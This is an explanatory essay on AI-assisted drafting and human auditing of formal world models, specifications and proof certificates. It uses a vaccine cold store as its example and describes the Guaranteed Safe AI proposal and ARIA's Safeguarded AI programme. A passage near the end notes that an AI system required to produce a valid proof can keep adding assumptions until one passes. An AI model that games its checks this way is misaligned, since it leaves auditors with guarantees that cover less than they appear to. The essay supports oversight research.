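# AI-Assisted Writing of Formal World Models and Safety Specifications That People Can Audit

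## Models, specifications and certificates, and what each can be checked against

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves acceptably in every situation that a description of the system allows. Engineers apply it to processor designs, operating-system kernels and aircraft controllers, where testing only a sample of situations is too risky. The proof relies on a world model and a specification. A world model is a mathematical description of the possible states of a system and its surroundings, and of how those states change. A specification states precisely which behaviours are acceptable, in a form that a machine can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this approach for AI systems, with a verifier that supplies a proof that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

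Specialists used to write these documents slowly by hand. AI systems can now draft them, along with the proofs, faster than people can read them. But a correct proof doesn't provide the intended guarantee if the model or specification is wrong, so a person still has to audit the drafts, which means judging by inspection and tests whether they express what people meant.

### A cold store for vaccines

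Heat degrades every vaccine, and freezing can ruin some of them for good, so clinics keep them between 2 and 8 °C. Take a cold store with a compressor, a thermometer and a controller that reads the thermometer once a minute. A world model of it fits in four lines:

- The state consists of the temperature T, in °C, and the compressor's setting, on or off.
- Each minute the controller switches the compressor on if T is 6 or above and off if T is 4 or below. Otherwise it leaves the setting alone.
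- Over the next minute T changes by +0.1 with the compressor off and by −0.2 with it on, plus a disturbance of at most 0.05 either way.
- At the start T lies between 4 and 6, and the compressor may be on or off.

The disturbance stands for everything the model leaves out, such as a warm afternoon or a crate of new stock. The model assigns it no probabilities and allows any sequence of disturbances within the bound, so a guarantee has to hold in all of the infinitely many possible histories.

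The specification in words is "the temperature is always between 2 and 8 °C". Getting from "keep the vaccines safe" to that sentence takes elicitation. This means using questions, examples or drafts to draw out what people want and know until someone can write it down precisely. Formalisation then translates the sentence from ordinary language into a formal one.

The formal language here is temporal logic, which exists for statements about time. Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known version for verifying programs in 1977. The operator G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on", so the specification becomes

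G (2 ≤ T and T ≤ 8).

Some temporal logics add time limits to the operators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* gives the example "whenever p holds in the future, q will hold within three time units", which is written G (p → F≤3 q). With time in minutes, the rule "if the store ever drops below 0 °C, it is back at 2 °C within two hours" is G (T < 0 → F≤120 (T ≥ 2)). Signal temporal logic, which *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) sets out for real-valued signals such as temperature, also gives "always" a start and an end, so a formula can cover a single day.

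Logicians call the 2-to-8 rule a safety property, which *An introduction to model checking* describes as "nothing bad ever happens". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a running compressor switching off. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, as people outside logic generally do, for whichever requirements matter most.

### An interval that serves as a certificate

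Simulating the store for a year would cover one history out of infinitely many. A better method uses only arithmetic to find where the temperature can be one minute after starting anywhere between 3.75 and 6.15 °C. In that minute, the temperature rises by 0.05 to 0.15 °C if the compressor is off and falls by 0.15 to 0.25 °C if it is on.

| Temperature now | Compressor | Temperature one minute later |
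|---|---|---|
| 6 to 6.15 | on | 5.75 to 6.00 |
| between 4 and 6 | on | above 3.75, below 5.85 |
| between 4 and 6 | off | above 4.05, below 6.15 |
| 3.75 to 4 | off | 3.80 to 4.15 |

Every entry in the right-hand column lies inside the interval, so a temperature inside the interval never leaves it. The store starts between 4 and 6, which is inside the interval, and the interval lies within the permitted 2 to 8. By induction over the minutes, the specification holds in every history the model allows.

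The interval is therefore a certificate, which is a mathematical object that a program called the checker can verify. If the certificate is valid, the system meets the specification in the world model. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes certificates as "efficiently checkable arguments" that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. ARIA wants a common language for many sorts of model, from differential equations to Markov chains, and for certificates, including probabilistic and neural ones.

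Written generally, with I for the interval, the checker has three things to confirm:

- every starting state is in I;
- if a state is in I, so is every state that can follow it;
- every state in I meets the specification.

*Large Lemma Miners* (2025), which is about hardware proofs, calls an object that passes all three tests a safe inductive invariant. Suppose somebody had proposed 3.9 to 6.15 °C for the cold store. At 4.05 °C with the compressor running, the temperature can fall to 3.80 °C, which is outside that range. *CIll* (2026) calls a state like the one at 4.05 °C a counterexample to induction. It rules out only the proposed certificate, and the store still stays between 2 and 8 °C. In this small model, the range from 2 to 8 °C happens to pass all three tests itself, and the tighter interval of 3.75 to 6.15 °C only adds that there are 1.75 degrees to spare at the bottom and 1.85 at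 the top. In larger systems, a true specification often fails the second test because it also allows states that the system never reaches but from which it would violate the specification. Someone then has to find a stronger statement that passes, which can be hard.

A solver is a program that can do this by searching automatically for a proof or a counterexample. A model checker is one kind of solver. A counterexample is a concrete behaviour that the model allows but that breaks the specification. If the controller's upper threshold were 8 °C instead of 6 °C, a solver could return a counterexample in which the store starts at 5.05 °C with the compressor off, and the disturbance raises the temperature as fast as the model allows. After 19 minutes the store is at 7.90 °C, which is below the threshold, so the compressor stays off. A minute later the store reaches 8.05 °C, which breaks the specification.

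For longer arguments, people use a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq. They or an AI system write statements and proofs, and the software checks every step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that Lean's checking program is deliberately small so that people can audit it. Its size matters a good deal when AI systems write the proofs, because people need to understand the checker but not the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues say a proof is much harder to find than to check, and estimate that a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code.

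World models, specifications, counterexamples and certificates all count as formal artefacts, and an AI system can draft any of them.

### Stating what must hold

The cold store's specification is declarative, meaning that it states what must hold but not how a machine should achieve it. The controller's rule is imperative because it gives steps to follow. *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models* (2015) makes the same distinction for business process models, between prescribing exactly how to do things and listing constraints that rule out unwanted behaviour. A world model can also be declarative. It can state the constraint that, with the compressor off, the next temperature lies between T + 0.05 and T + 0.15, whereas a simulator that draws a random number and adds it to T is a procedure.

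Declarative writing arguably suits an auditor. A pharmacist who knows nothing about compressors can judge the requirement "never below 2 °C" on its own. If the artefact is a list of requirements joined by "and", adding one can only rule behaviours out, whereas changing a step in a procedure can affect everything after it.

The idea that declarative models are easy to audit is still a hypothesis, and the limited testing described here points the other way. In *Making Sense of Declarative Process Models*, Haisjackl, Zugal and colleagues (2015) asked people to describe business processes from real declarative models. The readers tried to describe a sequence of steps, although the models contained only conditions. *Evaluating Perceived Usefulness and Ease of Use of CMMN and DCR* (2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 27 students understood imperative process models better than declarative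 ones. Both results concern business processes, and the student experiment was small. One plausible reason for the difficulty is that readers can't see the combined effect of several constraints by looking at any one of them.

### Too strict and too weak

A specification is too strict if it rejects acceptable behaviour and too weak if it admits unacceptable behaviour. It can be both at once.

"Always between 2 and 8 °C" is stricter than buyers of vaccine refrigerators require. The World Health Organization (WHO) *PQS performance specification* (2020), a standard for one class of mains-powered vaccine refrigerators, sets that range but allows brief excursions. The temperature may never exceed 20 °C or fall below −0.5 °C, and may not stay below 0 °C for more than an hour. After a dip below 0 °C, it must return to 2 °C within two hours. A refrigerator that reaches 8.5 °C for a few minutes violates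 the temporal-logic formula but can still pass the WHO test.

For an instance of too weak, replace the formula with a rule about averages. Mean kinetic temperature condenses a temperature record into a single number that gives extra weight to heat, because chemical decay speeds up with heat. For readings at equal time steps, in kelvin, and with the usual assumption about how fast decay speeds up, it is

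10,000 / −ln(average of e^(−10,000/T)).

A store that spends 23 hours at 6 °C and one hour at −12 °C has a mean kinetic temperature of 5.7 °C, which is well within range, even though its freeze-sensitive stock may have been destroyed.

Something close to this happened in Nepal. *Vaccine Cold Chain Performance Across Seven Provinces and Two Seasons in Nepal* (Gautam, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2026) reports temperatures from data loggers sent along the country's vaccine supply routes in the winter and summer of 2025. The mean kinetic temperature stayed between 2 and 8 °C on every route with data. On the Bagmati route in winter it was 5.6 °C, and the vaccines spent 99.6% of the monitored time in range. Yet a walk-in cold room on that route fell to −12.1 °C that winter, and a single freeze and thaw can irreversibly damage one of the vaccines the team tracked. Nobody tested the vials for freeze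 damage, so the harm is unknown. A specification of "in range 99% of the time" would also have been too weak, because the route would have met it despite the freezing temperature. WHO uses mean kinetic temperature alongside hard limits on cold.

Assumptions work the other way. Narrowing one weakens the specification, even though it looks cautious, because the machine has to meet the specification in fewer conditions. A promise of 2 to 8 °C "whenever the air outside is below 30 °C" is weaker than the same promise up to 45 °C. Summer temperatures on Nepal's southern plains routinely pass 40 °C, and the weaker promise would not apply then. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written code, specifications and proofs, includes a small example. A program takes a list and a position k, and the correct assumption is that k is less than the list's length. A draft that assumes k is less than the length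 minus one is too weak, because it lets through programs that fail on the last element. A draft that assumes k is less than the length plus one is too strict, because it requires programs to handle a position that does not exist.

Papers usually call the two tests "soundness" and "completeness", but disagree on which is which. In *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a sound specification does not reject valid implementations (it is not too strict), and a complete one rejects wrong ones (it is not too weak). *VERINA* reverses the terms, so a sound specification accepts only correct programs and a complete one accepts all correct programs. *VerusEval* (2026), which covers AI-written specifications for the programming language Rust, uses the same definitions as *VERINA*. A reader who interprets one paper's "90% sound" using another paper's definition may get the result backwards.

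A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds only because the situation it covers never arises in the model, and a checker accepts it like any other. The two-hour rule for recovering from 0 °C is true in the cold-store model only because the model's temperature never falls below 3.75 °C.

### What each artefact can be checked against

The certificate for the cold store can be checked against the model and the specification, which are both fully written down. The check is mechanical and covers every case, and its result does not depend on who or what proposed the interval. The model and the specification have no written reference of their own, so the model can only be compared with actual cold stores, and the specification only with what people want for their vaccines.

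Measurements can refute a model more conclusively than they can support it. Under this model, no reading can fall outside 3.75 to 6.15 °C, so a single trustworthy reading of −12.1 °C refutes the model for that store. Gautam and colleagues logged 18,187 hours at half-hour intervals. Even if every reading had fallen inside the range, the model could still have failed the next winter, for example if an open door had pushed the disturbance past its 0.05 bound.

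Comparing a specification with people's wishes is harder still, because those wishes are usually recorded only in the draft under review. Lahiri writes that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a program that sorts a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, with a valid proof, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. The paper's test set includes 182 program contracts paired with English descriptions that they do not match, and all 182 pass the verifier.

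Mathematicians who use proof assistants face the same limit. The checker certifies the formal statement, and *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) leaves it to the human authors to ensure that the definitions match the intended geometry. The statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people have less to check.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes an MIT project that used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof development runs to about 1.6 million lines. The two researchers did not have to inspect the proofs, because Rocq checks them. They still have to rely on the trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold and that no proof covers. They list the Rocq checker and their model of the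 hardware, and add that the top-level theorem has to be meaningful. The project exposed a bug in the published model of the RISC-V processor that the whole proof depends on, even though the RISC-V standard's own organisation had adopted that model. To rule out a vacuous theorem, the researchers ran the system in an emulator and saw that it prints output.

For the cold store, the trusted base contains the figures 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the accuracy of the thermometer, the match between the controller's real code and the rule in the model, the 2-to-8 formula and the checker. Only the interval no longer has to be trusted. As AI systems get better at proofs, more of the work can be done without having to be trusted, but the trusted base stays the same.

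### What an audit has to achieve

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining world models by how much safety they would offer. One level in the ranking is a model "fully audited by human domain experts", which can mean anything from experts spending a week trying to break the model to experts merely signing off on it.

Expert approval alone is a poor guide to a specification's quality. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no duplicates, so an empty result always satisfied it. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automated test found the flaw.

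An audit should come with two measured rates: how often the auditor catches errors and how often they reject correct artefacts. The second is needed because an auditor who rejects everything catches every error. Both can be measured by planting known errors in some artefacts and leaving others intact. Amster and colleagues did this for AI judges rather than people. An AI model that saw a requirement and a contract side by side wrongly disputed 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the errors planted in the English requirements. They also included contracts that had been rewritten without changing the meaning, so that a judge could not score well just by spotting signs of editing.

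We can use these rates to estimate how many accepted drafts are wrong. Suppose one draft in ten is wrong, and an auditor catches 80% of the wrong drafts and disputes 20% of the right ones. Out of 100 drafts, the auditor accepts 74, of which 2 are wrong. The error rate among accepted drafts is just under 3%, down from 10% before the audit, but the auditor has also disputed 18 correct drafts. Whether 3% is low enough depends on what the specification guards.

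An audit that finds nothing also needs to be checked. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether AI models can repair real software and prove the repair correct, used AI attackers to look for flaws in its own specifications. One role looked for wrong programs that the specification would accept, and another for scenarios in which the specification and the original request disagree. The attackers found almost nothing, which could mean either that the specifications were good or that the attackers were weak. *SWE-Proof* therefore applied the same procedure to specifications written by the AI models under test, and the procedure rejected between a third and two thirds of them, depending on the task. The paper still claims only that a stated attack, by a specific attacker on a specific budget, failed.

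The budget matters as much for people. Given an afternoon, most careful readers would probably notice that a rule about mean kinetic temperature ignores frost. But a drafting system can produce a hundred such rules in the same time, so the useful measure is the share of planted errors that a reader catches in a limited time, for example ten minutes per specification.

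## Plans for dividing the work between AI, solvers and people

Any plan for using AI-written drafts must settle which parts people will judge and which a program will check. David Dalrymple and colleagues offer one such plan, and ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme offers another. The two are closely related, since Dalrymple launched the ARIA programme and now advises it, and his co-author Nora Ammann directs it.

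### Grades for models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification should encode how much risk a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than will occur. The verifier must produce a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or something comparable. The definition does not depend on how developers built the AI system, so a neural network that nobody understands can qualify if the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

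The paper ranks approaches to each component by how much safety they would give if they worked. The world-model scale starts at 0, with no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models. People can test a level 2 generator by seeing whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. Specifications run from none at all (0), through natural language that a black-box AI system interprets (2) and hand-written rules for a few tractable properties (3), to a complete encoding of everything people might want (7). Verifiers run from no guarantee (0), through informal testing (1) and automated searches for failures (4), to proofs. An auditor would care most about these grades:

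| Component | Scale | Where auditing comes in | What ranks next to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | 3: causal models with probabilities, perhaps machine-made, that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they faithfully simplify physical laws |
| Specification | 0–7 | 5: AI writes the parts and people audit every one | 6: people write comprehensive specifications by hand |
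| Verifier | 0–10 | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs too long to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, because people can rely on a small checker. The auditor then only has to review the model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which describe uncertain events by drawing random values. They place these world models at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit them. An unchanged program can therefore rise from level 2 to level 3 after experts have read it, on the assumption that they would have noticed any errors.

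Level 5 for specifications has a different weakness. People can audit every part correctly and still approve a bad specification. Suppose the vaccine store has a rule that the compressor stays off while the door is open, and another that the temperature stays between 2 and 8 °C. A pharmacist could reasonably approve each rule, but if somebody props the door open on a hot day, no controller can satisfy both. A solver can find this conflict if the world model includes the door. It can't find a rule that everyone forgot to write, so people still have to look for missing rules, perhaps with AI systems suggesting candidates.

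The paper also suggests that AI systems could criticise draft specifications and generate cases on which two drafts disagree. This could greatly reduce the number of formulas people have to read. For example, a pharmacist who knows no temporal logic can choose between a strict rule and one that tolerates brief excursions by saying whether five minutes at 8.5 °C is acceptable.

Some readers will doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough for any of this. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can carry the doubt with it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

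(1 − ε)^n.

The cold-store model moves in one-minute steps, so a year has 525,600 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for a full year is only 59%. Reaching 99% requires an ε of about one in 52 million. Somebody has to estimate ε, because no proof supplies it, and a few months of temperature logs would not be enough data to tell those two values apart.

Human behaviour is harder to predict than a compressor's, so the paper proposes listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. The cold-store model treats its disturbance the same way. An auditor then only has to judge whether the set is wide enough, which is easier than judging whether a detailed psychological model is accurate.

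All of this is a proposal from a position paper, and its examples vary widely in how close they are to something a checker could use. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that both programs behave alike and that the new one lacks certain classes of security flaw. The world model consists of constraints on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification asks for precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations, and the world model is "a model of the human body". The authors say that some of their examples are more ambitious than anything yet realised. The medical example can't be audited yet because nobody has written its specification or world model.

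### ARIA's move from a gatekeeper to a toolkit

Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. ARIA first planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would create languages for models and specifications, and a platform to store them and check certificates. A second would use frontier AI to help experts model complex systems and to train controllers that a verifier could check. A third would test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. If these tests succeeded, ARIA expected them to help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

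A 2025 funding call covered human-computer interfaces for people's share of the work. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of that call, gives examples of how AI assistants could help people use these interfaces to write and review world models and specifications, and to review guarantees. The assistants could also help people look through sample trajectories, which are individual histories that the model allows, either as a quick sanity check or in a thorough search for failures. ARIA set aside £14.2m for three to six teams to work on the interfaces and the software behind them, with a decision after twelve months on whether each project should continue.

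The machine-learning part did not last. ARIA (2025) had invited bids for a single £18m grant to host all of it, with a deadline of 1 October, but had abandoned the selection by 28 November, when it published an interview about the change. It had also widened the scope of the tooling from controlling physical systems to "mathematical assurance and auditability" in general, including software and hardware verification.

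In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA gives two reasons for changing direction. Frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected, so it moved the £18m from training models to building tools. It had also come to think that timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely, so it turned to making society more resilient instead. On its programme page, ARIA adds that one of its starting hypotheses, that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, had proved false. A gatekeeper is much less useful if people can get the same capabilities without going through it.

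ARIA then chose cybersecurity as its first application and cancelled the planned second round of funding for physical systems, although the first-round projects continue. This changes what people will have to audit. A model of a drug supply chain has to describe factories, lorries and the habits of the people who load them, and there is no standard to compare it with. A model for verified software mostly describes a processor, which has a published standard, and an attacker, whose powers the team has to assume. Such models can still be wrong, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project exposed a bug in a RISC-V model. But ARIA will probably learn more from cybersecurity projects about auditing specifications and assumptions about attackers than about auditing models of the physical world.

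### Six tasks for people working with AI

ARIA argues that as AI systems search for proofs on a larger scale, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. This is almost true by definition. People may still have more to read, because a team that verifies a hundred components instead of one has far more specifications to audit, even if each is short. ARIA therefore wants tools for six tasks.

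The first two are authoring and elicitation. In authoring, people and AI systems develop models, specifications and research plans together, moving between ordinary language and formal text, or between text and diagrams. In elicitation, the tools help people state their goals and assumptions, including when the knowledge is tacit or spread among several people. For example, a nurse may know that the cold store door sticks open in wet weather. The disturbance bound of 0.05 should account for this, but nobody has asked the nurse about the door. A separate part of the programme covers combining the preferences of many stakeholders.

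ARIA says auditing should give people "justified confidence" in specifications and assumptions by bringing edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to their attention. This depends heavily on the AI assistant's reliability. A program can confirm that the model allows a counterexample the assistant offers, but no program will detect that the assistant left out the one edge case that would have changed the auditor's mind. ARIA lists a related worry among its open questions. Its approach assumes that AI agents can help a lot without being trusted blindly, but how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

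Scalable oversight means keeping a grounded understanding of research that moves orders of magnitude faster than people are used to. The tools should direct people's attention to where it is most needed and let them trace where a choice came from. For the cold store, an auditor might ask who set the disturbance bound, from what data, and which agent last changed it. ARIA wants the database to store models as structured objects and keep a history that includes dead ends, so that auditors can answer such questions. When two agents' changes conflict, the software should identify the constraint they violate together, whereas ordinary version control would only mark the conflicting lines of text.

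Iteration means updating models, specifications and guarantees as people learn more. Suppose new measurements show that the disturbance can reach 0.15 °C a minute. With the compressor off, the store can now lose 0.05 °C every minute on a cold night, and the controller cannot heat it. Starting from 4 °C, the store can drop below 2 °C after 41 minutes. A solver can report this within moments of the edit. People must then decide whether to buy a heater, insulate the store or accept a weaker specification, and whether their approval of the rest of the model still stands.

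The last task, run-time monitoring, checks incoming observations against the model while the system operates. The original cold-store model allows the temperature to rise by at most 0.15 °C in a minute. If it rises from 5.0 to 5.4 °C in a minute, the vaccines are still well within range, but the model no longer matches what is happening and the guarantee no longer applies. Staff can look for an open door before any stock spoils. But monitoring does not protect against a bad specification. If the specification limited only mean kinetic temperature, and the model allowed an hour of freezing temperatures, the store could freeze its vaccines without violating either.

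ARIA hopes that a small team could use such tools to "steer, audit, and trust" the work of a much larger fleet of agents. The six tasks are capabilities ARIA would like to see. The thesis does not rank them or specify how well a tool must perform any of them.

### Tools for seeing and editing a model

CatColab, from the Topos Institute, lets several people build a model together in a web browser. A user picks a kind of model, such as a causal loop diagram, and adds its parts one at a time. The software draws the result and can analyze it, for example by searching for feedback loops. The cold store would need two arrows, one from temperature to cooling (a warmer store gets more cooling) and one back from cooling to temperature (more cooling makes the store colder). An auditor can see straight away that the loop corrects itself, and can add or remove an arrow without writing a formula. But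 the diagram contains none of the model's numbers, so it looks the same whether the disturbance bound is 0.05 (safe) or 0.15 (unsafe).

The diagrams fit ARIA's wider plan to use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. ARIA's thesis includes CatColab in its reading list. ARIA regards circuits, program structures and many other kinds of model as diagrams, which to a category theorist are objects related under specific rules. It wants a common foundation that lets people combine models written in different languages. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, including one at Topos Research UK, and has asked these teams for a single dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. It plans for teams of people to use the languages first and AI systems later.

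HASH, a start-up, makes Petrinaut, an editor for Petri nets. A Petri net represents a process with circles for places or conditions, boxes for events, and tokens that move between circles when an event happens. In a net for vaccine deliveries, a token could stand for a crate, and the event "load" would move it from the regional store to the lorry. A warehouse manager could follow a crate through the net and notice that it goes straight from store to lorry, when real crates wait on a loading dock. Adding one circle and one box for the dock would let the model represent a crate waiting there for an hour in the sun.

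According to ARIA, HASH's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. These traditional interviews would make a useful baseline. Researchers could compare their results with what an AI interviewer elicits from the same people.

The University of Michigan's environment is based on type theory, in which every expression has a type, such as a temperature or a duration. If T is a temperature, an editor that checks types can reject the condition "T is below two hours" as soon as somebody writes it. It would accept "T is below 80 °C" even if 80 °C is the wrong limit, so an auditor still has to look for conditions that make sense but are wrong.

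### Security grants and measures of success

On 20 May 2026, ARIA opened its cybersecurity call for "Blue Teams" to build and verify security-critical components and a "Red Team" to attack them. In its essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA offered £20m and treated it as an open question how far AI-enabled formal methods could go beyond the current frontier. ARIA reports that it has since given £22m to eight projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. A further call accepts applications on a rolling basis. Innovate UK Business Connect lists funding of £2.5m to £3.5m per Blue Team and a cut-off of 31 October 2026 for one batch of applications.

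The teams work in eight-week sprints. ARIA requires them to back their key security properties with machine-checked proofs and to state their assumptions about attackers clearly. A central partner then attacks each system, which could produce evidence about specifications as well as software. A successful attack on a component with a valid proof must exploit something the proof did not cover, such as a specification that was too weak or a processor that behaves differently from its model, and would therefore point to an error in the trusted base. A failed attack is weaker evidence, but there is an encouraging precedent in HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, where verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

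ARIA defines success for the whole programme narrowly as "credible proof points", meaning demonstrations on systems that matter and a toolkit that makes them possible. This definition leaves open how to tell a good interface tool from a bad one. Users' opinions alone would be a poor measure of how well a tool supports auditing, because users will like a tool that makes every specification feel clear, even though it may also make them more willing to accept a wrong one.

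Neither the 2026 thesis nor the programme's page gives a figure for how often people using these tools catch a faulty specification or reject a correct one. The programme could measure both rates in a trial with planted errors, giving half the auditors the new tool and half plain text. Such a trial would not be expensive by the programme's standards.

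## What a proof about a model leaves for people to check

Anyone who plants errors for such a trial has to know where an error can remain despite a valid proof. Requirements engineers, who work out what a system should do before others build it, have a one-line formula for identifying these places.

### The world, the machine and the requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the idea in 1997 in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, and published a condensed version with Carl and Elsa Gunter in 2000. Zave recalls that she and Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic issues such as control. The formula is

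W, S ⊢ R.

W stands for assumptions about the world, S for what the machine does where it meets the world, and R for the requirement, meaning what people want to be true in the world. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from W and S together. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which takes its definitions from the 1997 paper, separates the three by grammatical mood. W is indicative because it describes the world as it would be without the machine or in spite of it, and S and R are optative because they express wishes.

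S is narrower than a specification in the sense used so far. For the cold store, R is the 2-to-8 rule, S is the controller's switching rule, and W is the rest of the four-line model. The interval from 3.75 to 6.15 °C is a certificate that W and S together entail R.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses a zoo turnstile as an example. The zoo wants entries never to outnumber payments. The controller detects when someone inserts a coin or moves the barrier, but not when someone enters, and it can't make anyone pay. It can lock the barrier, which is enough if nobody can move a locked barrier or get in without moving it. Both conditions are assumptions about the turnstile and its visitors, so they belong in W, and W is false if a visitor jumps over the barrier.

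They also require S to mention only things the machine shares with the world, constrain only what the machine controls, and depend only on the past. Under these rules, the cold store's controller can respond to the thermometer's reading but not directly to the air temperature. W therefore needs another assumption, unstated in the four-line model, that the reading equals the air temperature.

Zave and Jackson consider requirements work complete once engineers have a suitable W and S. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) describes the remaining work as largely a technical matter of implementing S. The 2000 version expresses that work as a second entailment, M, P ⊢ S, where P is the program and M describes the computer that runs it. The proof about the xv6 kernel is of this second kind.

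### An open door

A proof of W, S ⊢ R guarantees R only where W and S are both true. Suppose somebody props the cold store's door open to unload a delivery. W limits the disturbance to 0.05 °C a minute, but the open door raises it to 0.5. Even with the compressor on, the air now warms by 0.3 °C a minute. Starting from 6.15 °C, the top of the certified interval, it passes 8 °C in the seventh minute. If the room outside is warm enough and nobody comes back, the air passes WHO's absolute limit of 20 °C in the 47th minute, and by morning the vaccine is spoiled. The certificate is still valid because all three of the checker's tests concern the model, which hasn't changed.

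Unlike an open door, an error in the thermometer may not show up in the readings. If the thermometer reads 2.5 °C too high, the controller keeps the readings between 3.75 and 6.15 °C while the air moves between 1.25 and 3.65 °C, dropping below 2 °C in every cycle. Run-time monitoring does not detect the error, because each reading and each change between readings agrees with the model. Detecting it would take a second thermometer.

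S may misdescribe the machine. If S specifies that the controller reads the thermometer once a minute, but the installed one reads it once an hour, the air can warm by 9 °C between readings. S may also describe a machine that nobody can build. "The controller keeps the air between 2 and 8 °C" entails R without W, and a checker will accept the one-line proof. Jackson and Zave's rules exclude this specification because the controller switches a compressor and doesn't control the air directly.

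R can be wrong even when W and S are both true. The 2-to-8 rule applies to the air temperature, and a pallet that comes off a lorry at 25 °C may take hours to cool at its centre, while the air around it can stay in range the whole time.

An engineer can repair W by adding the door. Keeping the door open for at most five minutes, and then shut for at least 11, keeps the air below 8 °C. The engineer might choose a six-minute limit instead, because air that starts at 6.15 °C is still below 8 °C after six minutes. But if the door opens when the air is just under 6 °C and the compressor is off, the air gains 0.6 °C before the controller's next reading and can be at almost 8.1 °C after six minutes. A solver can find this case and prove the five-minute rule. Somebody still has to find out whether the staff shut the door within five minutes, perhaps by spending a day at the loading bay.

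Assumptions like this also go out of date. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the same entailment to machine-learning systems, says that failures often come from assumptions that people never spelled out, that don't hold in practice or that change over time. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) accounts for the limit in its method by having programs check the specification against the project's other artefacts and people judge whether it matches the world.

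### Assumptions that contradict each other

Suppose the engineer adds the door to W but forgets to delete the old limit on the disturbance. W now contains these three lines:

- In every minute, the disturbance is at most 0.05.
- The door is open for at least one minute a day.
- In any minute when the door is open, the disturbance is 0.5.

For a minute with the door open, the lines imply that 0.5 ≤ 0.05, so 0.45 ≤ 0. Ordinary algebra can then prove anything about the temperature. If T is above 8, multiplying both sides of 0.45 ≤ 0 by the positive number (T − 8)/0.45 gives T − 8 ≤ 0. So T is at most 8, which proves the upper half of the requirement. The same steps with −100 in place of 8 prove that the store is never warmer than −100 °C.

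Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, a principle logicians call explosion. If the world model W contains a contradiction, the checker can correctly accept a proof of the guarantee, because each step is valid. But the guarantee covers only the histories that W allows, and a contradictory W allows no histories, so the guarantee covers nothing.

A milder form of the problem is probably more common. An extra assumption weakens a guarantee but never invalidates its proof, so an AI system that has to produce a valid proof can keep adding assumptions until it finds one, without ever introducing a contradiction. I expect each added assumption to look reasonable on its own, so auditors should look hardest at those added after a failed proof attempt.

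A single history that satisfies every line of W shows that W has no contradiction. For the cold store, we can construct such a history with a few lines of arithmetic, and the xv6 team did something similar by running its system in an emulator. But in a language rich enough to describe arbitrary computer programs, consistency is undecidable, which means that no program can correctly decide for every possible W whether it is consistent.

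### Comparing one specification with another

A program that could confirm that an AI-written specification and an expert's accept the same behaviours would save people a lot of reading. A program can always do this in the simplest temporal logic, whose formulas combine a fixed list of yes-or-no facts such as "T is above 8", although long formulas may take it a very long time. In more expressive languages, a program can't always determine whether two specifications match.

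To see why, take any computer program P and run it at one step a minute. Rule A requires the store to be between 2 and 8 °C at every minute. Rule B is the same until P stops, and then allows up to 9 °C. The two rules are equivalent exactly when P never stops. A program that could decide equivalence for every pair of rules could therefore decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Solvers can still settle many pairs that arise in practice, and a checker can confirm a proof of equivalence once someone has found one.

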